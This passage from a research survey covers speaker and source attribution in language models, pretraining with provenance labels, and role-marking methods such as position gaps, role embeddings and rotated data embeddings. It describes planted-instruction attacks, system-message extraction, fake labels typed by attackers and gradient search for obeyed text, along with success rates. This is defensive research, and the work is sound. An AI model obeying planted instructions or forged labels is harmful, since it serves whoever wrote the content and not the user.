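| Find the spy | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.2% |

These tests used synthetic speech for at least the final question, but the improvement also appeared when five people recorded 100 of the conversations. With those recordings, accuracy on the preference questions rose from 50% to 98%. Scores for ordinary conversation with one user fell slightly on all eight parts of VoiceBench, a general test of voice assistants. Among the parts scored as percentages, the largest drop was about four points.

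### A secret on a shared assistant

Mistakes about speakers have practical consequences when people share an assistant. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in which one person tells a voice assistant a secret and adds something like "Let's keep this between us." Later, either that person or somebody else asks about the secret, and the assistant should answer only the person who told it.

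On the English version, the open models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 76.1% of the time. This fell to 66.3% when nobody had asked for secrecy and the model had to infer that the information was private. In a control with no secrets, every model answered about 90% or more of a second speaker's questions correctly. So the models could follow the conversation but had trouble adjusting their answers to the person asking.

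Wang and colleagues also tested two-turn dialogues in which the speaker changed half the time. For three open models, between 58.7% and 60.6% of errors came after a change of speaker, about one and a half times as many as when the same person continued. For a text model that received speaker tags, the share was 50.1%.

They suggest that the models had trained mostly on conversations with one speaker. That is plausible, but the share of errors is a poor measure of how well a model tracks people. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the share was 50.9%, almost even, yet the model handled only 66.1% of the secrets correctly.

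Fine-tuning helped here too. Kimi-Audio, an open model, improved its accuracy on the secrets from 49.6% to 83.9% after training on a set that included about 4,000 hours of such dialogues. The share of its errors that followed a change of speaker fell from 60.6% to 55.0%. An impostor with a similar voice still lowered its accuracy to 77.5%.

### Speakers on the page

Written text lacks the sound of a voice, but it often has other clues to who is speaking. Bornheim, Grieger and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on labelled Bundestag speeches in *Speaker Attribution in German Parliamentary Debates with QLoRA-adapted Large Language Models* (2023). The model had to find reported speech or thought in a speech and identify its source, message and addressee. In "wir wissen" ("we know"), for example, "wissen" is the cue word and "wir" the source.

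When the researchers supplied the cue words, the model's F1 score for the roles was 0.891, where 1 is perfect. When the model had to find the cue words first, its score was 0.804, mainly because it labelled other text as reported speech. So by 2023, fewer than 200 labelled speeches were enough to make a base model fairly good at this task. The study does not show how much of that skill the model already had.

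Novels show more of what pretraining contributes. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) used 22 English novels with more than 35,000 quotations. Some quotations were introduced by a name ("Sarrasine cried"), some by a pronoun or description ("she said"), and some had no introduction. The best system in the paper was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a network that reads text but does not generate it.

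Before fine-tuning, ModernBERT represented two mentions of the same character, such as a name and a later "he", as more alike than mentions of different characters. But it represented quotations by the same speaker as hardly more alike than quotations by different speakers. This suggests that it learned to recognise mentions of the same character from unlabelled text, and to connect characters to their lines from labelled examples. However, the comparison measured only overall similarity, and a trained probe might have found more information about speakers.

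A model can also answer from its memory of a famous book instead of from the passage it is given. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) replaced a speaker's name in a passage with a new one and asked Llama 3 8B who was speaking. For *Pride and Prejudice*, it gave the new name 59% of the time and the original name, which was nowhere in the passage, 23% of the time. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model that it had seen the book in training. Good results don't require memory of the book, though. The larger Llama 3 70B made three mistakes in 1,442 quotations from a novel published after the model's training data ended.

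Speakers are harder to track in meetings and group chats. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a language model to match each numbered speaker in council transcripts to a name, usually one the person had given at the start. The model's surnames agreed with human labels 74% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the model gave a real name to the wrong speaker.

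Group chats normally show a name beside every message, but software can lose that name before the model answers. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which condense a long chat into notes and look up the relevant ones later. The best system answered 46.0% of questions about simulated workplace chats correctly. Plain keyword search over the original messages reached 43.2% and beat four of the five agent memory systems. In most failures, the model never received the message it needed. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary search-based system had failed, and many test more than authorship. Still, condensing the chats lost information about speakers, much as Dolma lost the structure of its Reddit threads.

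### Named speakers and inferred ones

Xu and colleagues built a test called SpeakerBind to measure how much names help. In it, several people talk separately to one assistant, often about the same subjects but with different facts, and one of them later asks something like "What hobbies did I practise?" The table compares errors on this test with those on novels and shared secrets.

| Task and model | Speaker named | Speaker inferred |
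|---|---|---|
| Quotations in novels, Llama 3 8B | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| Quotations in novels, fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.7% | 10.7% |
| SpeakerBind, Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 75.8% |
| Shared secrets, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6% | 33.9% |

In the novels, the inferred cases are quotations the narrator does not introduce. Llama had little trouble with pronouns, with an error rate of 6.9%. The two columns contain different quotations, so those without an introduction may also be harder in other ways.

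The secrets allow a closer comparison, because the same model handled them in text with speaker tags and in audio with only the voices. Its error rate with the tags was 11.6%, so about a third of its errors in audio would remain even if it always knew who was speaking. The rest came from working with sound, which includes mishearing words as well as confusing voices.

SpeakerBind removes nearly all clues to the speaker from the words, so without names, many of its questions have no answer that a model could find. The score without names is therefore mostly not due to a failure of reasoning. Ordinary transcripts contain many more clues. On an existing set of questions about meetings, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.4% with speaker labels and 81.8% without them. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti and Smith, 2025) found that the way a person uses language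 can identify them even in a transcript full of recognition errors. A high score on real conversations is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the labels.

A language model can use voice cues to tell speakers apart, but it can also rely on them too much. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to turn each voice into a few vectors that replace the speaker's written name, and left the language model unchanged. With these vectors, Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.4% on SpeakerBind, close to its 71.9% with names. When the researchers gave the relevant turns the wrong voices, the score fell to 3%. On the meeting questions, the wrong voices lowered the score from 83.7% to 66.8%, well below the model's score with no speaker information.

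## Pretraining with the source of each document attached

Most of the training described in earlier sections that improved attribution came after pretraining. By then, a network has practised guessing authors from their wording on trillions of tokens. It might work better to change pretraining itself by attaching a record of each text's source, called *provenance metadata*. Corpus builders often have this record already, because a web crawler needs a page's address to fetch the page, but they usually leave it out of what the network reads.

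Researchers have been restoring source information to pretraining documents since 2019, mostly to make models easier to steer or cheaper to train. Few of them asked whether a model could then tell who had said something, so their results are only indirect evidence about misattribution.

### Codes for collections, identifiers for documents

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that always began with a *control code* naming the collection it came from, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a Reddit forum for horror stories. The code gave the model information about the source that a network trained on plain text has to infer as it reads.

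Pages from one large web collection also carried their addresses, and made-up addresses could steer the model. Given a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm", it wrote about Bush and Blair if the date in the address was September 2007, Obama and Cameron if it was 2014, and Trump and May if it was 2018. (Blair had in fact left office by September 2007.)

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to rank the collections most likely to have produced a given text:

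p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

Here c is a control code and x is the text. They gave every code the same prior probability p(c), because the largest collections otherwise ranked too high. The top match for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet was Project Gutenberg. The top match for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but removing the full stop changed it to a forum for simple explanations. The method finds the collection that a text most resembles, so it will attribute a good imitation to the source imitated. Chat models that go by style have the same weakness.

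In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues wanted a model to name the training document behind an answer. They wrote 100,000 artificial documents, each containing facts about two to four fictional people, with no fact in more than one document. Each document had an identifier built from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

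They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents, with the identifiers included in the text, and fine-tuned it on questions about half of them. When asked where Lora Johnston works, for example, it had to answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the document's identifier. They then tested it on questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in pretraining.

When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite documents from the untuned half. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model's first choice of document was then right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But the repetition added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made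 the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping one identifier at the end and teaching the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it needed less computation and also worked reasonably well.

So a network can store a link between a fact and its source if training puts the two close together and later tuning trains the network to produce both. The experiment made this easier than it would be in practice. The software limited the model to identifiers that existed, and the training data included several shuffled copies of each document. Most real facts also appear in many documents, so there would often be no single right source.

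### A web address on nine-tenths of the training text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried source labels on ordinary web text at a larger scale. In their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), every document in the first 90% of training begins with "URL:" and the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, followed by a blank line and the text. The training program computes the loss only on the text, so the model reads the address but does not learn to predict it. In the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no addresses, so the model learns to work without them.

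Gao and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the addresses raised average test scores at every size. The 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without addresses. The model without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo reached the same score with a third less data. These figures come from a single training run per setting.

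The cooldown was essential. A model that had addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% when the test questions came without them.

After the cooldown, an address in the prompt still affected the model. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A Wikipedia address made toxic text several times less likely. Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, which raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's score barely changed.

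### What the label contributes

Gao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the addresses mattered by replacing them with random strings, using the same string for every page from a given site. The average score was again 56.7%. The model evidently benefits from labels that show which documents belong together, even when the labels are meaningless.

However, the groups do not have to be sources. Another language model read each document and wrote a label for it, such as "technology leader biography", and these labels gave 56.6%. Two articles on the same subject by opponents could share such a label, so the benchmark gain is not evidence that a model has learned to keep sources apart.

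Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of label in *Beyond URLs*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put the label either before the document, where the model only read it, or after it, where the model had to predict it. The table shows average scores on nine tests. Without labels, the model scored 46.7%.

| Label | Before the document | After the document |
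|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Five tokens that are always the same | 47.1% | not tested |

Labels placed before the document helped only when they were detailed. With the full address or the detailed quality score, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels placed after the document saved at most about 20% of the tokens. Combining the two most effective labels, the address and the quality score, gave about the same result as using neither.

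The last row is a reason to interpret these scores cautiously. Five fixed tokens produced nearly half the gain of a full address, even though they carry no information about any document. Fan and colleagues found that the network's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, so it had apparently used them to sort documents by quality. For real addresses, attention was a poor guide to which parts helped. Most of it went to the opening "https://", but adding that part alone did not raise the score. The site name and the rest of the address each raised it, and using both raised it more.

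Both studies put labels into pretraining, but a developer could simply add the source to the prompt. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) measured how much labels in pretraining add beyond that. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same news articles, one with each article's web address, country and continent in front and one without. They then asked both models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", and named the country and continent in the prompt. They counted how often a model's ranking of the answers moved the right way for both countries in a pair.

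With one billion parameters, the model pretrained without labels did this for 6.04% of 1,700 pairs, and the model pretrained with labels for 7.78%. With three billion, the figures were 21.36% and 24.13%. Labels thus added about 30 pairs at the smaller size and 47 at the larger, while the increase in size added more than 250. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain from labels. In further tests on predicting news text, using the web address alone worked nearly as well as using all three labels, and no label made up for leaving a continent out of the training data.

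### What a labelled network no longer has to infer

With a label at the start of a document, the network doesn't have to guess the source. As with role tags, the label can't reduce the total loss over the document by more than the uncertainty it removes. If there are a million equally common websites, that limit is about 20 bits. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model in the MeCo study had a loss of about 3.7 bits per token, or 3,700 bits on a document of 1,000 tokens, so naming the site could reduce the loss by at most about half a percent. A full address can reduce it more, because its last part often summarises the page. Better prediction of labelled text therefore can't explain much of the gain in test scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that the network may learn to favour useful sources, or may organise what it learns more neatly, but they do not know which.

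Attaching the source also has a drawback, because training then no longer rewards the network for inferring the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, demonstrated this with artificial languages. They built each sequence of symbols by making five choices between two sets of grammar rules, which gives 32 possible grammars. The label recorded the first choice, the first three or all five. Half of the training sequences carried the label, and the rest had blanks in its place.

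They then gave each trained network the beginning of a sequence, without a label, and let it write the rest. The table shows how often the whole sequence was grammatical.

| Tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | 1 choice labelled | 3 choices labelled | 5 choices labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
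| 50 | 83.4% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

With five-token prompts, the networks trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts they recovered, and those trained on partial labels did slightly better than the network without labels. The full label brought no clear benefit at any length. Similarly, a probe could not detect the grammar in the networks trained on detailed labels after five tokens, but most of the gap had closed by 50 or 100 tokens.

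Higuchi and colleagues explain the trade-off by separating two skills that prediction requires. In their account, the network learns from labelled sequences how to continue a text once it knows the grammar, but it learns to recognise the grammar from the text only from the unlabelled half. This is plausible, but one of their measurements fits it badly. A network that could not recognise the grammar after five tokens should have predicted the next token worse than the others did, yet the losses of all four networks at that position differed by only 0.0001.

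In a study of models pretrained on real web text, Fan and colleagues trained probes to tell apart 13 writers for the *Guardian* newspaper. The probes did best on the models pretrained with web addresses or detailed topics, and worst on the model without labels. This may not contradict the grammar study, because the probes read the network's state after up to 100 tokens, by which point the networks in the grammar study had largely caught up. The *Guardian* writers may also favour different subjects, so the probes may have picked up topic as well as style.

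Being less inclined to guess the source of a short text might be an advantage for an assistant. "Yes, please commit" contains little evidence of who wrote it, so a model should rely on the role tag. Training rewards a network for using labels when they come before the text. If they come after it, the network is instead rewarded for inferring the source from the wording, the habit that causes chat models to mistake who is speaking. But none of these studies trained a model with labels, tuned it for chat and then tested it on messages whose wording and role tag disagreed, so it is unknown whether the habit of using a web address would carry over to role tags.

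### Learning more from a trusted tag

A source label can also affect how much a network learns from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Some training examples were definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name. The tag was one of two random strings, one for a reliable source and one for an unreliable source.

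Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable one is "zubfel". In the first stage, the model trains on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, in separate examples, on questions about xyz whose answers fit Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen. It also trains on "zubfel abc Socrates", but the answers about abc don't fit Socrates, such as one that places abc in the United Kingdom. So only the definitions tagged "qwerty" help the model predict the answers.

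The second stage contained only new definitions, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "zubfel qwe Curie", with no questions. The researchers then asked the model what bgn and qwe did. It answered better about the aliases that had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded this and it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small, but it persisted over 20 repetitions with different aliases and tags.

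This contrasts with the notices that failed to stop models believing false documents. A likely reason is that the first stage here included examples in which the right answer depended on the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some support for a mechanism they call gradient alignment. After the first stage, a training step on a definition with the reliable tag moved the network's weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve its answers about that alias.

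The model seems to have learned which tag marks reliable text without retaining which tag had marked a given fact. When it answered questions about aliases from the first stage, probes could recover the tag from its activations only if the definitions had put the alias before the tag. A model trained this way might learn less from an unreliable source and still be unable to identify the source of what it did learn.

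When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. This result remains unexplained, and it did not appear when they trained the model on both stages at once.

### From the page to the speaker

Each of these labels applies to a whole document or a single short statement. A forum thread may have fifty contributors, but the page's URL is the same for every line, so the URL can't help a model distinguish one contributor's lines from another's.

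Training with document labels also doesn't teach the skill an agent needs most, noticing where one source stops and another starts. In MeCo, an address applies to the whole document, so the model never has to stop applying it partway through a text, as an agent must when a web page ends and the user speaks again.

Khalifa and colleagues came across this problem by accident. To use their hardware efficiently, developers pack several documents into one training sequence. When the network could attend from one document to the next, it linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, which severely damaged its citations. Khalifa and colleagues solved this by blocking attention between documents. Gao and colleagues did the same for speed and better scores. A chat assistant can't use that solution because it has to read the user's request and the web page together, while still keeping track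 of which is which.

Training for that would require labelling every quotation, reply and speech in a document with its author. No one appears to have published a general-purpose text model trained on such labels, either in pretraining or in the later "mid-training" that some developers add. The nearest examples are specialised dialogue models. *PLATO-XL* (2021) describes a model pretrained on social media conversations that adds a signal to each token's embedding to distinguish the participants. Its developers had noticed that models trained without such a signal tended to mix up information from different people. *MPC-BERT* (2021) goes further and makes attribution part of the loss. It hides the speaker of one message and trains the network to find an earlier message by the same person.

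The best recent evidence comes from speech. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a model on about 10,000 hours of recordings with every utterance labelled. The model had to write the speaker's gender, emotion, language and identity, and then the words. Software joined about 40 utterances into each training sequence, with overlaps and silences, so the model had to detect changes of speaker. The researchers then fine-tuned it to transcribe conversations and label the speakers.

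The table shows the percentage of words that each version attributed to the wrong speaker in recordings of meetings and of telephone calls, after the same fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Meetings | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 6.94% | 3.34% |
| Words only, separate utterances | 6.94% | 3.10% |
| Labels and words, separate utterances | 6.09% | 3.01% |
| Labels and words, joined utterances | 5.38% | 2.77% |
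| The same, but with the words before the speaker's identity | 5.61% | 2.94% |

Pretraining on transcription alone did not reduce speaker attribution errors in meetings, but adding speaker labels to the same recordings did. The benefit remained after fine-tuning that also included speaker labels, which suggests that labels in pretraining can provide a benefit that later training does not fully replace. Shi and colleagues did not test joined utterances without labels, so some of the improvement in the fourth row may come from joining the utterances.

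The last row is the most relevant to text models. When the model wrote the words first, it could use them to guess the speaker, and it became slightly worse at telling speakers apart. Shi and colleagues suggest that the words gave the model a shortcut, so it learned less from the voice. A text corpus with span labels should probably also put the speaker's name before the words, as a play does. Unlike text, though, speech still contains the voice as evidence of the speaker when the label is gone.

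### What it would take to label every speaker

A web address adds a handful of tokens to a document of hundreds or thousands. Labels on spans add proportionally more. If the average forum post has 80 tokens and its label has six, the corpus grows by 7.5%, far less than the 80% that Khalifa's repeated identifiers required. MeCo's savings might even offset this increase if they carried over to span labels.

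Getting the labels is harder. Forums, chat logs, plays and parliamentary records already have them, and a corpus builder could keep them in one consistent format with little work. For novels and news reports, software would have to work out who is speaking. Gao's team spent about 1,500 GPU hours having a model write a topic for each document, roughly as many as it took to pretrain the 1.6-billion-parameter model itself. Naming the speaker of every quotation would require closer reading, and the attribution systems described earlier still make many mistakes when the text does not introduce the speaker.

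Names also raise privacy concerns, since many forum users never agreed to have a model learn who they are. The random strings in the MeCo study suggest that a developer could avoid this by replacing each username with a code that stays the same within a thread and means nothing outside it. The network could still learn that two posts have the same author, which it needs to follow a conversation.

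Some text will always lack a source label, and a model does badly on it without practice on unlabelled text, which the cooldown provides. This practice teaches the model to work without labels, but for an agent it might be safer to treat the source of an unlabelled command as unknown. A developer could train for that by marking such spans "unknown" instead of leaving the label out. Gao and colleagues did this for pages from less common websites, and their model kept most of its gain.

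False labels are more dangerous because training can make a model trust a label more than is justified. A web address identifies where a crawler found a page, but the text may be a copy or a stranger's comment. In one version of Krasheninnikov's experiment, each tag correctly indicated a definition's reliability 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more readily than true ones with the distrusted tag.

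An attacker could exploit that trust by typing the label. MeCo's addresses are ordinary text, and adding factquizmaster.com improved the model's answers even though no such site existed. A web page could therefore claim a better source than its own by including an address, just as a developer can steer the model by adding one. Fan and colleagues enclosed their labels in special tokens, which prevents exact copies, but the small networks described earlier still followed imitations of such tokens. A pretraining corpus with span labels would therefore need some documents that contain false labels typed by their writers, with the genuine label showing who typed them.

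## Marking every token with its source

Chat software can identify the role of every token because it assembles the stream. A role tag gives the network this information only once per message, in a few tokens at the start. The network must then keep track of the role throughout the message, even if it contains a long web page with imitations of the tag. Several groups have therefore tried to attach the role to each token in a form that no text can imitate.

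### What fine-tuned models learned instead of roles

Training a model to respect ordinary role tags can appear to work without teaching it the roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. They then tested it on requests that broke the system message's restrictions on what it could answer. They also added a sentence lifting the restriction, which the model should have obeyed only if it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model had refused 100% and 74% of the time, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking.

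In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of the training data so that models could not simply memorise what an attack looks like. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message sets a task and the user's text is the input. For example, if the task is to label questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" is "Hypothetical". In the tests, the system message was an instruction to check a password, and the user's text was an attempt to get around the check or extract the system message. The share of attacks that Llama resisted rose from 0–10% to 33–90%, depending on the test set.

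The researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages to find out what the model had learned. Its answers stayed largely the same, though they should have changed if it was going by role. It was apparently following whichever text resembled its training tasks. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its success rate to between 72% and 96%.

The improved model had a different weakness. When the system message opened with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant", accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy fell much less when the same remarks came after the main instruction. Putting blank filler before the instruction also caused failures, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. So the model had learned to treat text near the very beginning as the system's and to give everything later about equal authority. This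 resembles the probe results for gpt-oss-20b, in which the representation of system text weakened with distance.

Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining is partly responsible. Pretrained networks are very good at marking the first tokens of a text, but they were trained on far less text with chat separators, so their mechanisms for using the separators are weaker.

### A gap in the position numbers

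To make the boundary between roles easier to detect, they skipped *d* position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets position *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1. The order within each message stays the same, and a user cannot change the position numbers by typing. They chose *d* = 512 for Llama and *d* = 256 for Gemma using validation data. The table shows how often models trained on the original 2,300 examples resisted the user's text.

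| Test set | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the system message, Gandalf 1 | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Protecting the system message, Gandalf 2 | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Protecting the system message, TensorTrust | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Refusing false access, TensorTrust | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also reduced the harm from opening remarks. It only slightly lowered performance in ordinary use, where Llama's accuracy at checking passwords was 96% or 97%, depending on the size of the gap, compared with 98% without one. Training the separator tokens helped much less than the gap did.

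A gap is still only indirect evidence of a role. A token 600 positions before the model's reply might belong to the system message or to the beginning of a long user message. The experiments also had just two roles in a fixed order. An agent's conversation may switch between the user, tools and the model's own words dozens of times, and it is unclear how a few large gaps would identify all of them.

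### Adding a vector for the role

A more direct method is to change each token's embedding according to its role. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave the network one extra vector for each of four roles: system, user, outside data and the model's own output. If token *m* is the word xₘ and has role hₘ, the network receives

eₘ = E[xₘ] + s[hₘ]

where E is the usual table of word embeddings and s is the table of role vectors, which the model learns during fine-tuning.

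Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the word "delete" had the embedding (3, 1). Adding a user vector of (0, 0.5) makes it (3, 1.5) in a user's message, and adding a data vector of (0.5, −0.5) makes it (3.5, 0.5) on a web page. The software chooses which vector to add, so the page's author can't type the user's version.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. Some of the instructions come with a text to work on. The researchers planted other instructions in such texts and measured how often the model ignored them. With special separator tokens alone, the model ignored them 50.6% of the time on average. Adding role vectors raised this to 66.4%. When the training data included planted instructions, both versions ignored almost all those of familiar kinds, and the vectors raised the rate for less familiar kinds from 82.9%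 to 90.3%.

Role vectors barely changed general ability. In a standard comparison with a reference model's answers, the model trained on ordinary data won 72.1% of the time with the vectors and 72.7% without them. In further experiments with Llama 3 8B and a larger set of conversations, the vectors raised resistance to planted instructions by 5 to 25 points. Two of the three Llama 3 models answered slightly fewer harmless requests, and the third answered about 10% more.

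In *Role embeddings: making authorship more salient to LLMs* (2025), Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman tried a similar idea on Llama 3. They added the embedding of the word "user" to every user token and that of "assistant" to every assistant token, then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples. They tested the model on messages containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves. Normally, the more such exchanges a message contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. That likelihood grew more slowly in the model with the added embeddings than in one fine-tuned the same way without them.

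People also use examples for legitimate purposes, and one version of the model with role vectors was worse at continuing number sequences than the model fine-tuned without them. Panickssery and Ackerman thought this might be because they had introduced the vectors after most of the model's training was over, and proposed using them from the start of chat tuning.

They also described how training could defeat the method. At first, the added vectors disturb the network and raise its loss. The easiest way to reduce it may be to subtract the vectors, which would return the network to its old behaviour. In a LessWrong comment, charlescye likewise guessed that the hard part would be getting models to use the information.

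### Turning data tokens through a right angle

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, made the change larger and fixed it in advance. Their method distinguishes only instructions from data. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding, while a data token receives a rotated one:

instruction: e = E[x]

data: e = R E[x], where R turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a)

In a two-dimensional example, the vector for "delete" remains (3, 1) in an instruction and becomes (−1, 3) in a web page. The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Changing the vector this way adds no parameters for the network to learn.

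Some algebra suggests why a rotation might be harder to discard than an added vector. Suppose a linear step M makes the two versions of every word identical. If the versions differ by an added vector s, M only needs to satisfy Ms = 0, so it can delete one direction and keep everything else. If they differ by a rotation R, M must satisfy M(R − I)e = 0 for every embedding e, where I is the identity matrix. Since R − I is invertible, M must be zero if the embeddings span the whole space, which would erase the words along with their roles. Real embeddings may be concentrated in fewer dimensions, and a transformer is not linear, so the algebra doesn't prove that a rotation is harder to discard.

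In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input, whether the tokens were marked by adding vectors or by rotating their embeddings. In later layers, the probe's accuracy on the model with added vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, but it stayed highest on the model with rotated embeddings.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on an updated version of Alpaca that contained no planted instructions. Their ordinary models also had separator tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded, averaged over the six models.

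| Test | Ordinary | Added vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.4% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| StruQ, familiar placement | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other placements | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Rotation also raised a separate score by 12.3 to 44.1 points. This score measures how well a model follows an instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part. General ability changed little, except that Mistral 7B followed legitimate instructions less often on one of two measures.

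The averages combine models with very different results. In the third row, most of the improvement came from Qwen3 8B, which fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, and Mistral 7B, which fell from 33.4% to 9.6%. Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%. Qwen3's baseline also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 29.3 points.

The added vectors helped much less in Zverev and colleagues' study than in Wu and colleagues', even on the same base model. For Llama 2 13B, Wu and colleagues reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 49.4% to 33.7%, while Zverev and colleagues reduced it only from 45.3% to 44.2%. The two groups used different versions of Alpaca and chose their training settings differently, which may explain the gap, but a gain that nearly disappears in a close repetition is not dependable.

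ASIDE helped even though its training examples gave the model no reason to stop judging roles by content. The rotation may work by disrupting what the model learned in pretraining, rather than by adding a cue that the model has to learn to use. A pretrained network has learned to recognise "delete" as (3, 1), so the rotated version, (−1, 3), may trigger instruction-following less strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, an internal direction associated with instructions was active on 39% of the tokens in planted instructions without ASIDE, and on 15% with it.

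An intervention supports this account. When the researchers gave a planted instruction the embeddings used for genuine ones, the ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often. The wording was the same, so the role mark must have caused the difference. This is cleaner evidence than the steering experiments on role probes produced, but it shows only that the model followed the instruction more often, not that it attributed the instruction to a different speaker.

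### Repeating the signal in every layer

A mark at the input can fade as the network processes it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore added a role vector again in every layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ represents token *i* at layer *j*, kᵢ is the token's privilege level, and each layer has its own table Sⱼ. The three levels were instructions from the system or user, data, and the model's response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tables contain about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model's parameters. The idea has a precedent in how transformers track word order. Early models added position information only at the input, while many newer ones use it in every layer.

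Kariyappa and Suh trained three base models on Alpaca, then on versions of it with planted instructions. The second stage used either correct answers or pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, fixed sets of planted instructions succeeded at most 1% of the time with every method of marking roles, even plain separators. The researchers therefore ran a harder test, using access to the model's internals to search for text that would make it obey the planted instructions. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

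| Model and second stage of training | Separators | Vectors at the input | Vectors in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, correct answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answer pairs | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
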